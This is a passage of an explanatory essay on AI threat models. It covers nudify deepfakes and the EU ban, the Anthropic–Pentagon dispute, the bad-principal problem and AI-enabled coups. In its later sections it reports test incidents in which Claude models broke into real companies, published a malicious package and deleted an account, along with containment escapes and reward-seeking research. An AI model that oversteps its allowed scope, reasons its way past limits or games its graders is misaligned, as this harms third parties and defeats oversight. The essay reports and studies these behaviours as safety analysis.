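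In practice, the developer decides whose wishes the model follows. A model that refuses the man's request to undress his colleague is putting its developer's wishes above his, or acting on values the developer trained into it. The colleague's protection therefore depends on the developer wanting to protect her. If Virginia and Oregon are right about xAI, a model perfectly aligned with its developer would still have generated the image.

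Christiano also sometimes describes alignment in terms of what "we" want. This makes no difference in the paperclip example, because nobody wants a world full of paperclips. But the man and his colleague both belong to "we," and they want opposite things. Christiano later said he shouldn't have defended his narrow definition by calling the problems it leaves out less urgent, because it is bad to use a definition to change research priorities.

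### A threat model for the woman in the photograph

A threat model that starts from the developer's assets would also leave out the person in the picture, and xAI's lawsuit against the user fits that approach well. The method helps her only if the engineer first chooses her as the party to protect.

Once the woman in the photo is the protected party, the user is an obvious adversary. An ordinary portrait of her is enough to work from, and some sites require only an email address and make the first few pictures for free.

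The service operator also belongs on the list. A nudify site earns money from the pictures, and the states say xAI expected to profit from them too. The operator also receives her photo and can keep both the original and the fake. Mantzarlis found that at least two sites send photos to a model they label as Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. If another company runs that model, that company could have a copy too.

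For a woman targeted by these tools, the attack surface is every photo of her that someone else can get. She can reduce it by staying out of photographs, but many people can't do that and keep their jobs. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members to deepfake pornography, including about one in six of the women. Those 50 cases cover several kinds of exposure, some much less serious than others. Eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online. For 22, a page with the member's biography or portrait linked directly to AI tools for making such images.

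The consent checkbox is a poor trust assumption because it relies on the honesty of the person it is supposed to stop. A general image tool can avoid the need to establish consent by refusing to make intimate images from any photo of a real person, although adults who want such images of themselves then have to go elsewhere.

A service that wants to allow consensual pictures must check with the person in the photo. *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026), by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, proposes a mandatory consent request before an AI system depicts a real person. But to send that request, the service would have to find out who the person is, and a system that identifies strangers from their faces would itself be a serious privacy threat. The service could instead require a live camera image that matches the photo, so that people could edit only pictures of themselves. That would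 still fail if someone forced the person in the photo to sit in front of the camera.

### What the EU ban covers

EU lawmakers and member states agreed in May 2026 to ban AI systems that make sexualized deepfakes, following the outrage over Grok (Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026)). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added the ban to the AI Act of 2024. The ban began to apply on 2 December and covers realistic images, video and audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent." A second clause bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent.

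Michael McNamara, who helped steer the law through Parliament, called it "an outright ban on AI nudification apps" (European Parliament's *AI Act*). The law is less strict about general image tools. The table shows when a *provider*, the company that puts a system on the market or into service, breaks the rules.

| The AI system | Does the provider break the rules? |
|---|---|
| Its purpose is to make intimate images of people who haven't consented | Yes |
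| Such images are a foreseeable and repeatable result, and it lacks adequate safeguards | Yes |
| It has adequate safeguards, but a user gets past them | No, but the provider has to correct misuse that it sees or that people report |

Grok as it was in December 2025 would probably be in the second row, though the ban came too late to apply to the images it made then. A consent checkbox would probably not keep a site out of the first row, because under the regulation a system intended for intimate images should reliably collect and demonstrate the depicted person's consent.

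The law combines the two ways of describing harm fairly well. Its examples of safeguards include refusal training, which an alignment researcher would recognize, along with filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection. It also calls for providers to plan, as a security engineer would, for foreseeable misuse, including attempts to get around the safeguards.

However, safeguards can be adequate if they match the state of the art and "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images. Suppose users send a service two million undressing requests and it blocks 99.9 percent of them. That is a very good average, but the service still produces 2,000 pictures. The average also greatly overstates how well the service protects a woman whose former partner will keep trying until a request works.

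The ban's wording also excludes realistic, partly nude pictures that show no intimate parts or sexual activity. A user who asks for a picture of a stranger in a bikini, rather than naked, may therefore get one that humiliates her but is not banned.

The ban is harder to apply to users than to providers. It covers *deployers* who use a system to make the banned material, including by getting around a safeguard. But the AI Act doesn't count people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes as deployers, so a man who uses AI at home to undress a colleague in a photo is probably not bound by the ban. He may still be breaking criminal law, which the Act leaves in place.

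### Getting the sites offline

Providers that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover. National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban, and people can complain to them or go directly to court, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The Commission has enforcement powers over AI systems embedded in very large platforms, which would include Grok on X.

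On the first day of the EU's ban on AI nudification, nine of the ten most popular nudify sites were still online, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The tenth, which was under Estonian law, seemed to have come down. "A ban that nobody enforces is like a speed limit without speed cameras," said Lena Schilling, an Austrian member of the European Parliament and a past target of deepfakes. After one day it is too soon to judge enforcement, but small sites outside the EU could ignore the fines for a long time.

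The sites depend on other companies that are easier to reach. Mantzarlis found that they use services from Cloudflare and Google, and that the platform behind one of them advertised on Meta. The ban doesn't apply to hosting or advertising a nudify site, so the Commission is using the Digital Services Act to ask Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such apps off their services. Shultz and colleagues want to go further and require app stores, payment companies, hosts and domain registrars to check whom they serve. They also want regulators to act on their own initiative, since current rules rely on victims to find and report the images.

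These companies can do little about an open model on someone's own computer. Koever reports that a person who removes the safeguards from such a model counts as the provider of a new system and is liable for it. Regulators can pursue that person if they publish the altered model, but may never learn about one that stays on a private machine.

Regulators also need a lawful way to test the sites that remain. A fictional woman can't give or refuse consent, and uploading a real woman's photograph would do to her what the ban is meant to prevent. Mantzarlis suggests legally protecting tests that use real photographs donated for the purpose, or else giving regulators full access to how the sites process uploaded images.

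## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, went to court over what the military could do with Claude, and each side treated the other as a danger. The user under suspicion was the US government, rather than a private user whom a government could try to stop, such as the man who undresses a colleague in a photo.

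### Two conditions and a deadline

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. Anthropic's terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon saw no security risk in these terms at the time. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

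That fall the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept. If Amodei refused, Hegseth said, he would designate Anthropic a *supply chain risk*, a label that shuts a company out of defense work because someone could use its products to spy on or sabotage the military. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat Anthropic both as a danger to national security and as essential to it.

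Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and told defense contractors to end all business with the company, an order the government later conceded had no legal basis. Anthropic received the formal notice on 4 March. That same day the Pentagon's negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, was still emailing Amodei about contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

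### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth relied on two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

| | Section 3252 of the defense code | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add a function to, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add a function to, take data from, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
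| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: designation unlawful | 25 September 2026: exclusion upheld, 2–1 |

In California, Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and that it had denied the company a fair chance to respond. She doubted that officials feared sabotage, because after the designation they were discussing how to work with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos.

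The appeals court's majority found that Anthropic's speech had not caused the exclusion. As the extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) explains, Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon kept giving it work, acting only when Anthropic rejected a contract term. The majority also held that any failure to give advance notice was harmless, since Anthropic had responded afterward and Hegseth had turned the company down.

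Both courts can be right about the laws, because the 2018 act is broader. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. Their conclusions about free speech are much harder to reconcile, since both courts considered the same posts by Hegseth.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings that favored the government in three major cases since 2018. The exclusion under the 2018 act stands in the meantime. After the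 California ruling, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government would probably appeal.

### The customer as a harmful principal

Anthropic's two restrictions guard against different dangers. Amodei objected to autonomous weapons on the grounds that Claude couldn't yet do the job reliably and that a mistake could be grave. If an officer sends a drone to destroy a tank and it destroys a bus instead, the officer may be a good principal whose model made a mistake.

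Part of the objection to surveillance was similar, since Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But Amodei also argued that AI enables a kind of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. An agency might be allowed to read any one person's public posts, and the agents that identified forum users for a few dollars each suggest that it could do this cheaply for millions of people. People could then lose the ability to criticize the government anonymously, even if Claude worked as the agency wanted and the agency obeyed the law.

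In the threat model for domestic surveillance, the protected party is the American public, and the adversary is any current or future official who wants to use Claude to watch them. The attack surface includes every prompt sent to Claude on the Pentagon's systems, none of which Anthropic can see. By Christiano's definition, a model that compiles files on Americans at an official's request is aligned with that official.

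Anthropic's main defense against this adversary was a contract. Lin found that the usage policy is "a purely contractual limit," which Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing. The policy therefore depends on the trust assumption that officials will keep their word. It would do little to stop an official willing to break it secretly, although a contractor's employee who noticed could point to the rule and refuse to take part. The Pentagon's preferred wording, "all lawful uses," also relies on trust, because the public has to hope that the law forbids enough and that officials obey it.

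Training Claude to refuse would protect the public better, since the refusal would work even where Anthropic couldn't see the prompts. It would also give the Pentagon a reason to distrust the model.

### The developer as a security risk

The government's threat model reverses the roles, treating the military as the protected party, the developer as the adversary, and the model as the means of attack. Michael set this out in a four-page memo, calling Claude "a black box controlled by a hostile party" and warning that Anthropic could disable it or change its behavior during a military operation.

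Lin found nothing in the record to support that last claim. Once Anthropic hands the model over to the Pentagon or a contractor, Anthropic can't access, alter or shut it down. On 17 March Michael was still warning that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from new versions.

That remaining risk is real, because a new Claude model could contain behavior that the Pentagon doesn't want. Anthropic can't patch a deployed model as it would ordinary software, so it trains a new one to replace it. But the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each model before using it, and Lin faulted the government for not explaining why those tests would be insufficient.

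A security engineer could have explained that random testing can easily miss a fault that few prompts trigger, and that a saboteur could choose an extremely rare trigger. But this is true of any developer's model, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models. The government argued that Anthropic was different because officials couldn't trust it. Lin answered that a supplier doesn't become a potential adversary by asking questions or stubbornly insisting on its terms.

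Two incidents help explain the government's distrust. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders offered to consider exceptions to the two restrictions, but the Pentagon would have had to call the company in real time to request one. A commander would not want to ask a supplier for permission during an attack. Later, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Press reports linked the episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and the record contains no sign that Anthropic tried to stop it.

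### What the majority and the dissent decided

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that Anthropic admits to building restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. The majority did not need to find that anyone had committed sabotage. In one of the cases where restrictions got in the way, in 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this.

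Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the legal definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it," as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic had said it has no remote "kill switch," but the majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behavior through each new version, and that the Pentagon can't rely on models that are never updated.

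Troncoso and her colleagues likewise treated the toll company as an adversary without accusing it of anything, but they designed a system in which its motives mattered less. The Pentagon could have done something similar by keeping a tested version of Claude in service while it examined the next one, and by having another developer's model ready. Hegseth instead excluded Anthropic and accused it of "betrayal."

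The majority accepted this "clean break" because checking how every contractor used Claude would have been slow and uncertain. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Anthropic's lawyer argued at the hearing that the government could choose not to buy the model if it didn't meet the government's needs. Canceling the government's own contract would not by itself have kept Claude out of contractors' products, though Lin thought ordinary procurement rules could solve that problem.

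Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Because the 2018 act lists "manipulate" alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function," she read "manipulate" as covering only conduct that is intentionally subversive and deceptive. In her view, Congress didn't mean the law to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

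Henderson's distinction between open and secret restrictions matters because a buyer can plan around a restriction the supplier discloses in advance, or choose another model, while a hidden restriction might first appear in combat. The majority's best answer is that even an open restriction can have unclear boundaries. It thought the dispute over the overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would do what it needed. Thayer (2026) makes a similar point in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling in Anthropic PBC*, arguing that Lin gave too little weight in her ruling to the uncertainty that arises when the supplier of a critical AI system reserves control over lawful military uses.

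The majority's reading could apply to every leading developer, because they all train their models to refuse some requests, such as help with biological weapons, and the majority might call that manipulation. The secretary would still have to determine that an exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. But the majority accepted his determination in this case without requiring much detail, so this requirement may not protect other developers well.

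### Faithful models and bad principals

*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) discussed this kind of conflict before the Pentagon dispute, calling it the *bad principal problem*. If the party a system is aligned with wants to misuse it, better alignment makes the harm worse. The paper defines alignment as doing what the developer intends, so an aligned model can refuse a dangerous user but still serve a dangerous developer.

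To prevent this, Guest and colleagues recommend keeping powerful aligned models away from malicious actors. Governments could, for example, block such actors' access to large computing clusters and limit the release of the most powerful open models. Criminal penalties could deter misuse, and society could prepare by fixing software flaws before attackers exploit them. Much of this depends on governments behaving well, and it is unclear who would block a government's own access to computing power or prosecute officials it wanted to protect.

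Inchul Yum was more pessimistic, arguing in 2024 that progress on alignment would probably make the world less safe overall, because a system that is easier to align is also easier for malicious people to control. He was replying to Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who had argued that language agents (programs that use a language model to plan and act) are easier to align and so reduce the risk of humans losing control of AI.

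Kirk-Giannini, in *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, agrees that there may be a trade-off but thinks Yum measured it incorrectly. Yum listed good and bad results of powerful aligned AI, such as cancer detection and surveillance, and judged that the bad outweighed the good. Kirk-Giannini argues that only the difference alignment makes should count, and better surveillance software would probably arrive whether or not anyone solved alignment. Yum also left out the catastrophe alignment research is meant to prevent, in which humans lose control of a powerful AI.

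Suppose there is a 5 percent chance of losing control of AI without alignment research, and a 2 percent chance of an equally bad catastrophe through misuse. If alignment research cuts the first risk to 1 percent and raises the second to 4 percent, the total falls from 7 to 5 percent, and the research is worth doing. If it raises the second to 8 percent instead, the total is 9 percent, and Yum is right. Nobody knows the real numbers, but Yum would need an argument about both. The closest he comes is to say that misaligned systems are often harmless, like translation software that garbles a name. As Kirk-Giannini replies, people who fear a catastrophe are thinking of far more capable systems that pursue unintended goals competently.

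Kirk-Giannini has the better argument overall, but the Pentagon dispute supports Yum on autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused to allow Claude to be used in them because it was not reliable enough. If alignment research produced a model that did exactly what a commander wanted, that objection would no longer apply, and both good and bad commanders would have a more useful weapon. Guest and colleagues describe a related danger, that a system could become safe enough for its developer to have an incentive to deploy it but not safe enough to benefit society. For example, an army might accept a drone that hits the wrong target one time in 50, even though it would be too dangerous for the people living nearby.

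In *The AI Alignment Paradox*, West and Aydin describe another way that alignment could help the wrong people. They argue that a model has to know what is bad to know what is good. As training sharpens that distinction, someone may find it easier to reverse, so that the model does what it was supposed to avoid and otherwise works as before. West and Aydin are worried about an outsider who turns the model against its developer's values, whereas a model with a bad principal causes harm by doing what that principal intended.

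Their article is an opinion column, and they say only that alignment may have this effect. The danger also depends on whether the attacker can retrain the model or only send prompts. Even if they are right, a badly aligned model would not be safer, since it could do harm without an attacker.

West and Aydin use "misalign" to mean turning a model toward opposing values, without saying whose values are better. This neutral definition is useful for describing the Pentagon dispute. If the military removed a model's refusal to help with surveillance, Anthropic would call the result misaligned, while an official might say that the model finally served its lawful principal.

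### AI-enabled coups

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider an extreme case of the bad principal problem. A person who wants to seize power illegally has always needed help from soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI systems can do their work, the plotter no longer needs their consent.

Suppose an illegal order needs the cooperation of 100 people, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is

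1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4 percent.

One refusal might not stop the order, but it could expose it. If 100 copies of one model do the work and behave alike, they all refuse or all obey, so with the same 5 percent chance of refusal, the plotter succeeds 95 percent of the time. Soldiers influence one another, so their decisions aren't independent either, but they are likely to vary more than those of identical copies of a model.

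Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. Leaders could have AI systems that are loyal only to them. Someone could build a *secret loyalty* into a model, so that it seems to serve everyone but actually serves one person. Or a small group could have sole access to the most powerful models. To prevent this, Davidson and colleagues want developers to train models not to assist with coups, outsiders to check models for secret loyalties, and more than one group to have access to the most powerful models.

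The first two routes support opposite sides of the Pentagon dispute. Anthropic has reason to fear a harmful principal, in this case a head of government with a perfectly obedient military AI. A government should fear that a developer will give its AI a secret loyalty, which testing could miss. An honest developer should therefore welcome tests by its customers. Any developer could create a secret loyalty, so the risk doesn't justify singling out one company without evidence.

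### Refusals that bind the developer

Anthropic addresses the first danger in Claude's constitution, which tells Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. Askell and Carlsmith compare Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and want Claude to be one of the "many hands" that a power grab has traditionally required.

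Claude may openly decline to take part, but it may not lie, sabotage the work, or resist retraining or shutdown, even if it concludes that Anthropic is guilty of extreme misconduct. Anthropic has good reason to set these limits, because Claude's values might be wrong in ways nobody has noticed, and a model that resisted its developers whenever it disagreed would be very hard to correct.

If one Anthropic employee asked Claude to help rig an election, Claude's refusal could stop him. If the company's leaders wanted that help, they could train a new version that didn't refuse, and the constitution tells Claude not to resist the retraining. A trained refusal therefore restrains a customer that can't retrain the model more than it restrains the developer, which can. The constitution published in January 2026 also covers only Anthropic's general-access models, and Anthropic says that some of its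 specialized models don't fully fit it, so outsiders can't assume that Claude Gov would refuse the same requests.

Training a model to refuse its principals shifts some power to whoever writes its values. Hegseth had a point when he objected to "unelected tech executives" having a veto over the military, even though Anthropic's restrictions covered only two uses and left the military free to buy another model. A veto is less dangerous than command, because a developer that can only make its model refuse can't use it to launch an attack. The developer's power grows if the military comes to rely on one model, or if the refusals are broad and depend on the model's own judgment.

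Removing the refusals transfers this power to whoever issues the orders, and a model that obeys every order will also obey an official's illegal ones. A better arrangement would make it hard for either the developer or the customer to change the rules alone. The developer could publish what the model refuses to do, let customers test those refusals, and let independent auditors compare each new version with the last.

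Congress could also set some of the rules. If it banned mass surveillance with AI, "all lawful uses" would no longer include such surveillance, and Anthropic would not have to impose that restriction on its own authority. A model trained to refuse such work would then be enforcing a decision by elected lawmakers, even when an official tried to ignore it.

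## Models that entered real systems during tests

Anthropic and the Pentagon each feared what the other might do with Claude. In 2026, several Claude models also broke into real organizations' computers, although nobody wanted them to. They did it during *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which a model has to break into a made-up company's machine and retrieve hidden text. Developers run these tests before releasing a model to find out how much it could help a human hacker. Anthropic ran the models without the filters that normally block such work so that it could measure their full ability.

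Anthropic began looking for such cases after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models had escaped a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic reported three incidents on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In September it published a longer assessment and added a fourth incident, which its first search had missed.

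### Four tests with an open connection

In every case, Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. But the test machines could reach the open internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises. The prompts also didn't specify which systems were off limits.

| Model | How it came to attack outsiders | Harm |
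|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally cut off its own target, tried eight times to abandon the task, then looked elsewhere | It took control of an outsider's machine and read one person's personal information |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It couldn't find the flag, then found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one | It took login details and several hundred rows of data, and deleted a user's account |
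| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a malicious software package on a public site, expecting the fictional company to install it | Fifteen outside systems ran the package, and Claude used one system's login details to enter a security company's database |
| Internal research model | Its target shut down on schedule, so it searched about 9,000 others | It broke into a company's systems and downloaded files |

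The malicious package could have done much more damage. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them, and the site removed the package after about an hour. By the time of the July report, Anthropic had made contact with two of the three organizations it covered, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

Other developers have had similar cases. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident with Mythos 5, which this time had been given internet access deliberately.

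### From operational failure to misalignment

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had false information about their situation, so they could "arguably reasonably" believe that real companies were part of the exercise. By September Anthropic thought it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

Mythos 5's reasoning changed the most during its run. Early on, it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution." It later dismissed this concern, partly because the machines showed a date in 2026, which it took as proof that the scene was staged. It then looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which it needed to open an email account, although an exercise is unlikely to require that. When security scanners installed its package,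 it concluded that they were scripted characters.

To check whether the evidence was ambiguous, Anthropic showed each piece separately to fresh copies of Mythos 5. The copies classified 79 percent of the pieces as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified the systems as real after about 1 in 100 of its actions. Anthropic also replayed the moment when the model settled on its plan, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which Mythos 5 acknowledged that the internet might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but it went ahead with the plan about as often as before.

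Anthropic concluded that the models were misaligned in two ways. They interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue (*biased reasoning*), and they kept pursuing the task even when that could hurt someone (*recklessness*). These faults are hard to classify under Christiano's definition, which separates an honest mistake from a failure to try to do what the principal wants. Mythos 5 seems to have made its mistake partly because doing so let it finish the task.

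Anthropic found no sign that any model hid its actions, coordinated with other copies or had goals beyond the exercise. The evidence that the models were honest is weaker. When Anthropic stopped the Mythos 5 transcript and asked about possible harm, the model admitted to some in 13 percent of its answers. That rose to 27 percent when the question came as a private note that the operators wouldn't read. Tools for examining the model's internal activity also showed faint hints of unexpressed doubts, though the tools can produce false readings.

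### An incident without an attacker

Nobody set out to attack these companies, so an engineer who listed only human attackers would have found none. The victims' own threat models should still have covered these intrusions, because to the victims Claude was like any other intruder from the internet, and it got in through basic weaknesses such as poor passwords.

The testers' threat model did not list companies outside the exercise as third parties to protect. An exercise full of invented companies looks harmless because nothing in it is real, as Anthropic admits, so it is easy to overlook what could get out of it.

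Several ordinary errors also had to coincide. Irregular gave a fictional company the name of a real one. Nobody checked the connection beforehand or watched the logs as the tests ran. In the Opus 4.6 case, the command for abandoning the task didn't work. Anthropic thinks a prompt explaining which systems were in scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. A list of adversaries has no obvious place for a misunderstanding between two well-meaning companies. It usually doesn't include the model either, although some security researchers would add it as an insider.

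### Containment without a motive

A security engineer can reply that she doesn't need to know why any of this happened. *Isolation* means that a machine has no route to the outside, and *least privilege* means that a program gets only the access its job requires. Claude needed to reach only the practice targets. If the test machines had been cut off from the internet, it would not have mattered whether Claude was malicious, reckless or confused. Anthropic agrees that the incidents would not have happened if the isolation had worked as intended.

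OpenAI has since rebuilt its research systems along these lines. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described controls meant to stop one compromised component from opening a path to the internet. OpenAI also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced programs' permanent access. By October, it had decided to end internet access for its leading models during training, according to Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026).

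The fullest statement is OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November. A Japanese news summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes three nested barriers. The first limits what the model can touch, the second separates its work from the underlying computer, and the third disconnects the whole group of computers from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models repeatedly try to break out. A monitor alerts security staff and stops the job if it detects that a model has reached the internet.

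Suppose each of three barriers has a one in 100 chance of containing a hole that a model can find. If the holes are independent, the chance that a model can get through all three is one in a million. But if all three barriers allow the same faulty service through, the chance may be close to one in 100.

OpenAI's containment failed on 20 September, when an agent in training found a gap in the network filtering and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but stopping the job took two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch also failed. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

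OpenAI has since built a central stop system, described in *Control Room*, that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system is also designed to stop the output if the system itself fails. The 35 seconds don't include the time people take to decide, so a model could keep producing output for an hour while they argue over whether an alert is real.

Developers also have to loosen containment before anyone can use the model for ordinary work. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's employees try a new model outside the isolated environment before its public release. The model can then reach the internet, the company's internal chat and its source code, so OpenAI depends more on alignment, filters and monitoring. Engineers can still restrict what the model does in those systems, but an employee who needs an agent to change live software has to give it enough access to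 damage that software.

### Predicting when it will happen again

Anyone who gives a model access needs to know when it is likely to misuse that access. Anthropic's replays help because they show that similar break-ins can have different causes.

Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise. The model acted against the company in about 69 percent of unaltered replays, and in 67 percent when Anthropic added a record showing that the business had existed for years. A notice that access was forbidden reduced the rate to 23 percent, and most of those cases were harmless page reads. A firm instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. Telling Opus 4.7 that a company is off limits should therefore work better than convincing it that the company is real.

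Mythos 5 stopped more often when it had recently been reminded of the rules. It stopped in 90 percent of replays when a reminder of what was in scope was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 percent when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. This suggests repeating the limits throughout a long task rather than stating them only at the start.

The internal research model eventually recognized a real company and stopped, which Anthropic had welcomed in July as a hopeful sign. But when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time. If it had an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have had about a 94 percent chance of stopping within 500. It might have continued for as long as the test ran if its decisions depended on one another.

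When Anthropic told the same model that it could end a broken task without penalty, the model gave up every time within four turns of losing its target. Three of the four incidents began when a model had lost its target or failed to find the flag there. Such incidents therefore seem most likely when a model can't finish its task and has no accepted way to quit. The engineer's diagram of the network would not have shown this, and giving the model an accepted way to quit is an easy fix.

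Training seems to help, though Anthropic can't say exactly why. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models caused harm only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the 30 percent may overstate how often they would harm a real company. Adding more alignment exercises to training also reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. Anthropic looked for a single cause of the biased reasoning in its training but didn't find one.

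### Reward-seeking

A model might also misbehave because it is *reward-seeking*. During reinforcement learning, an automated *grader* scores a model's work, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. A reward-seeking model does what it predicts a grader would score highly. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because the model behaves just like an intent-aligned one whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants.

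Researchers can tell them apart by making the two conflict, as Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Their team at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two copies of the same model, each on about 9,200 invented documents such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a task they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

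The researchers chose this indirect method because a model that reads about the grader's wishes in a prompt may recognize a test and behave accordingly. They also had to describe both parties' wishes. In early trials that described only one party's wishes, models tended to assume that the other party agreed, so a change in behavior could have been a response to either party.

Write R(G, D) for how often a model breaks the promise when it believes that the grader wants G and the developer wants D. The measure of reward-seeking is the gap

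R(finish, honesty) − R(honesty, finish)

A model that follows its grader has a positive gap, and one that follows its developer has a negative gap. The researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from two stages of a training run that included no safety training. The early version broke the promise 40 percent of the time under the first set of beliefs and 24 percent under the second, a gap of 16 percentage points. The late version broke it 87 percent of the time under the first set and 9 percent under the second, a gap of 78 points.

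The model also increasingly sided with the grader over users and OpenAI's leadership on trivial choices of programming style. To check the method, the team trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership, and the measure correctly identified each model's target. Training another model to cheat on tests raised its average shift toward the grader from 33 to 86 points.

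If a model seeks reward, punishing a bad action may teach it only that graders dislike that action in that setting. It could then pass every test and still misbehave when it thinks that nobody is grading or that the grader cares only about results. Højmark and colleagues therefore doubt that training in a wider range of situations will be enough to remove reward-seeking.

This could explain why a model would break into a company to capture a flag, but nobody has shown that it does. The o3 versions are old, had no safety training and faced mostly programming tasks. Reward-seeking increased during o3's training, but Anthropic found that biased reasoning did not increase during its own training runs.

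### Should designers treat the model as an adversary?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superhuman AI could wipe out humanity, wants AI designers to adopt a *security mindset*. In his view, they should assume that something intelligent, possibly the AI itself, is searching for flaws in their design.

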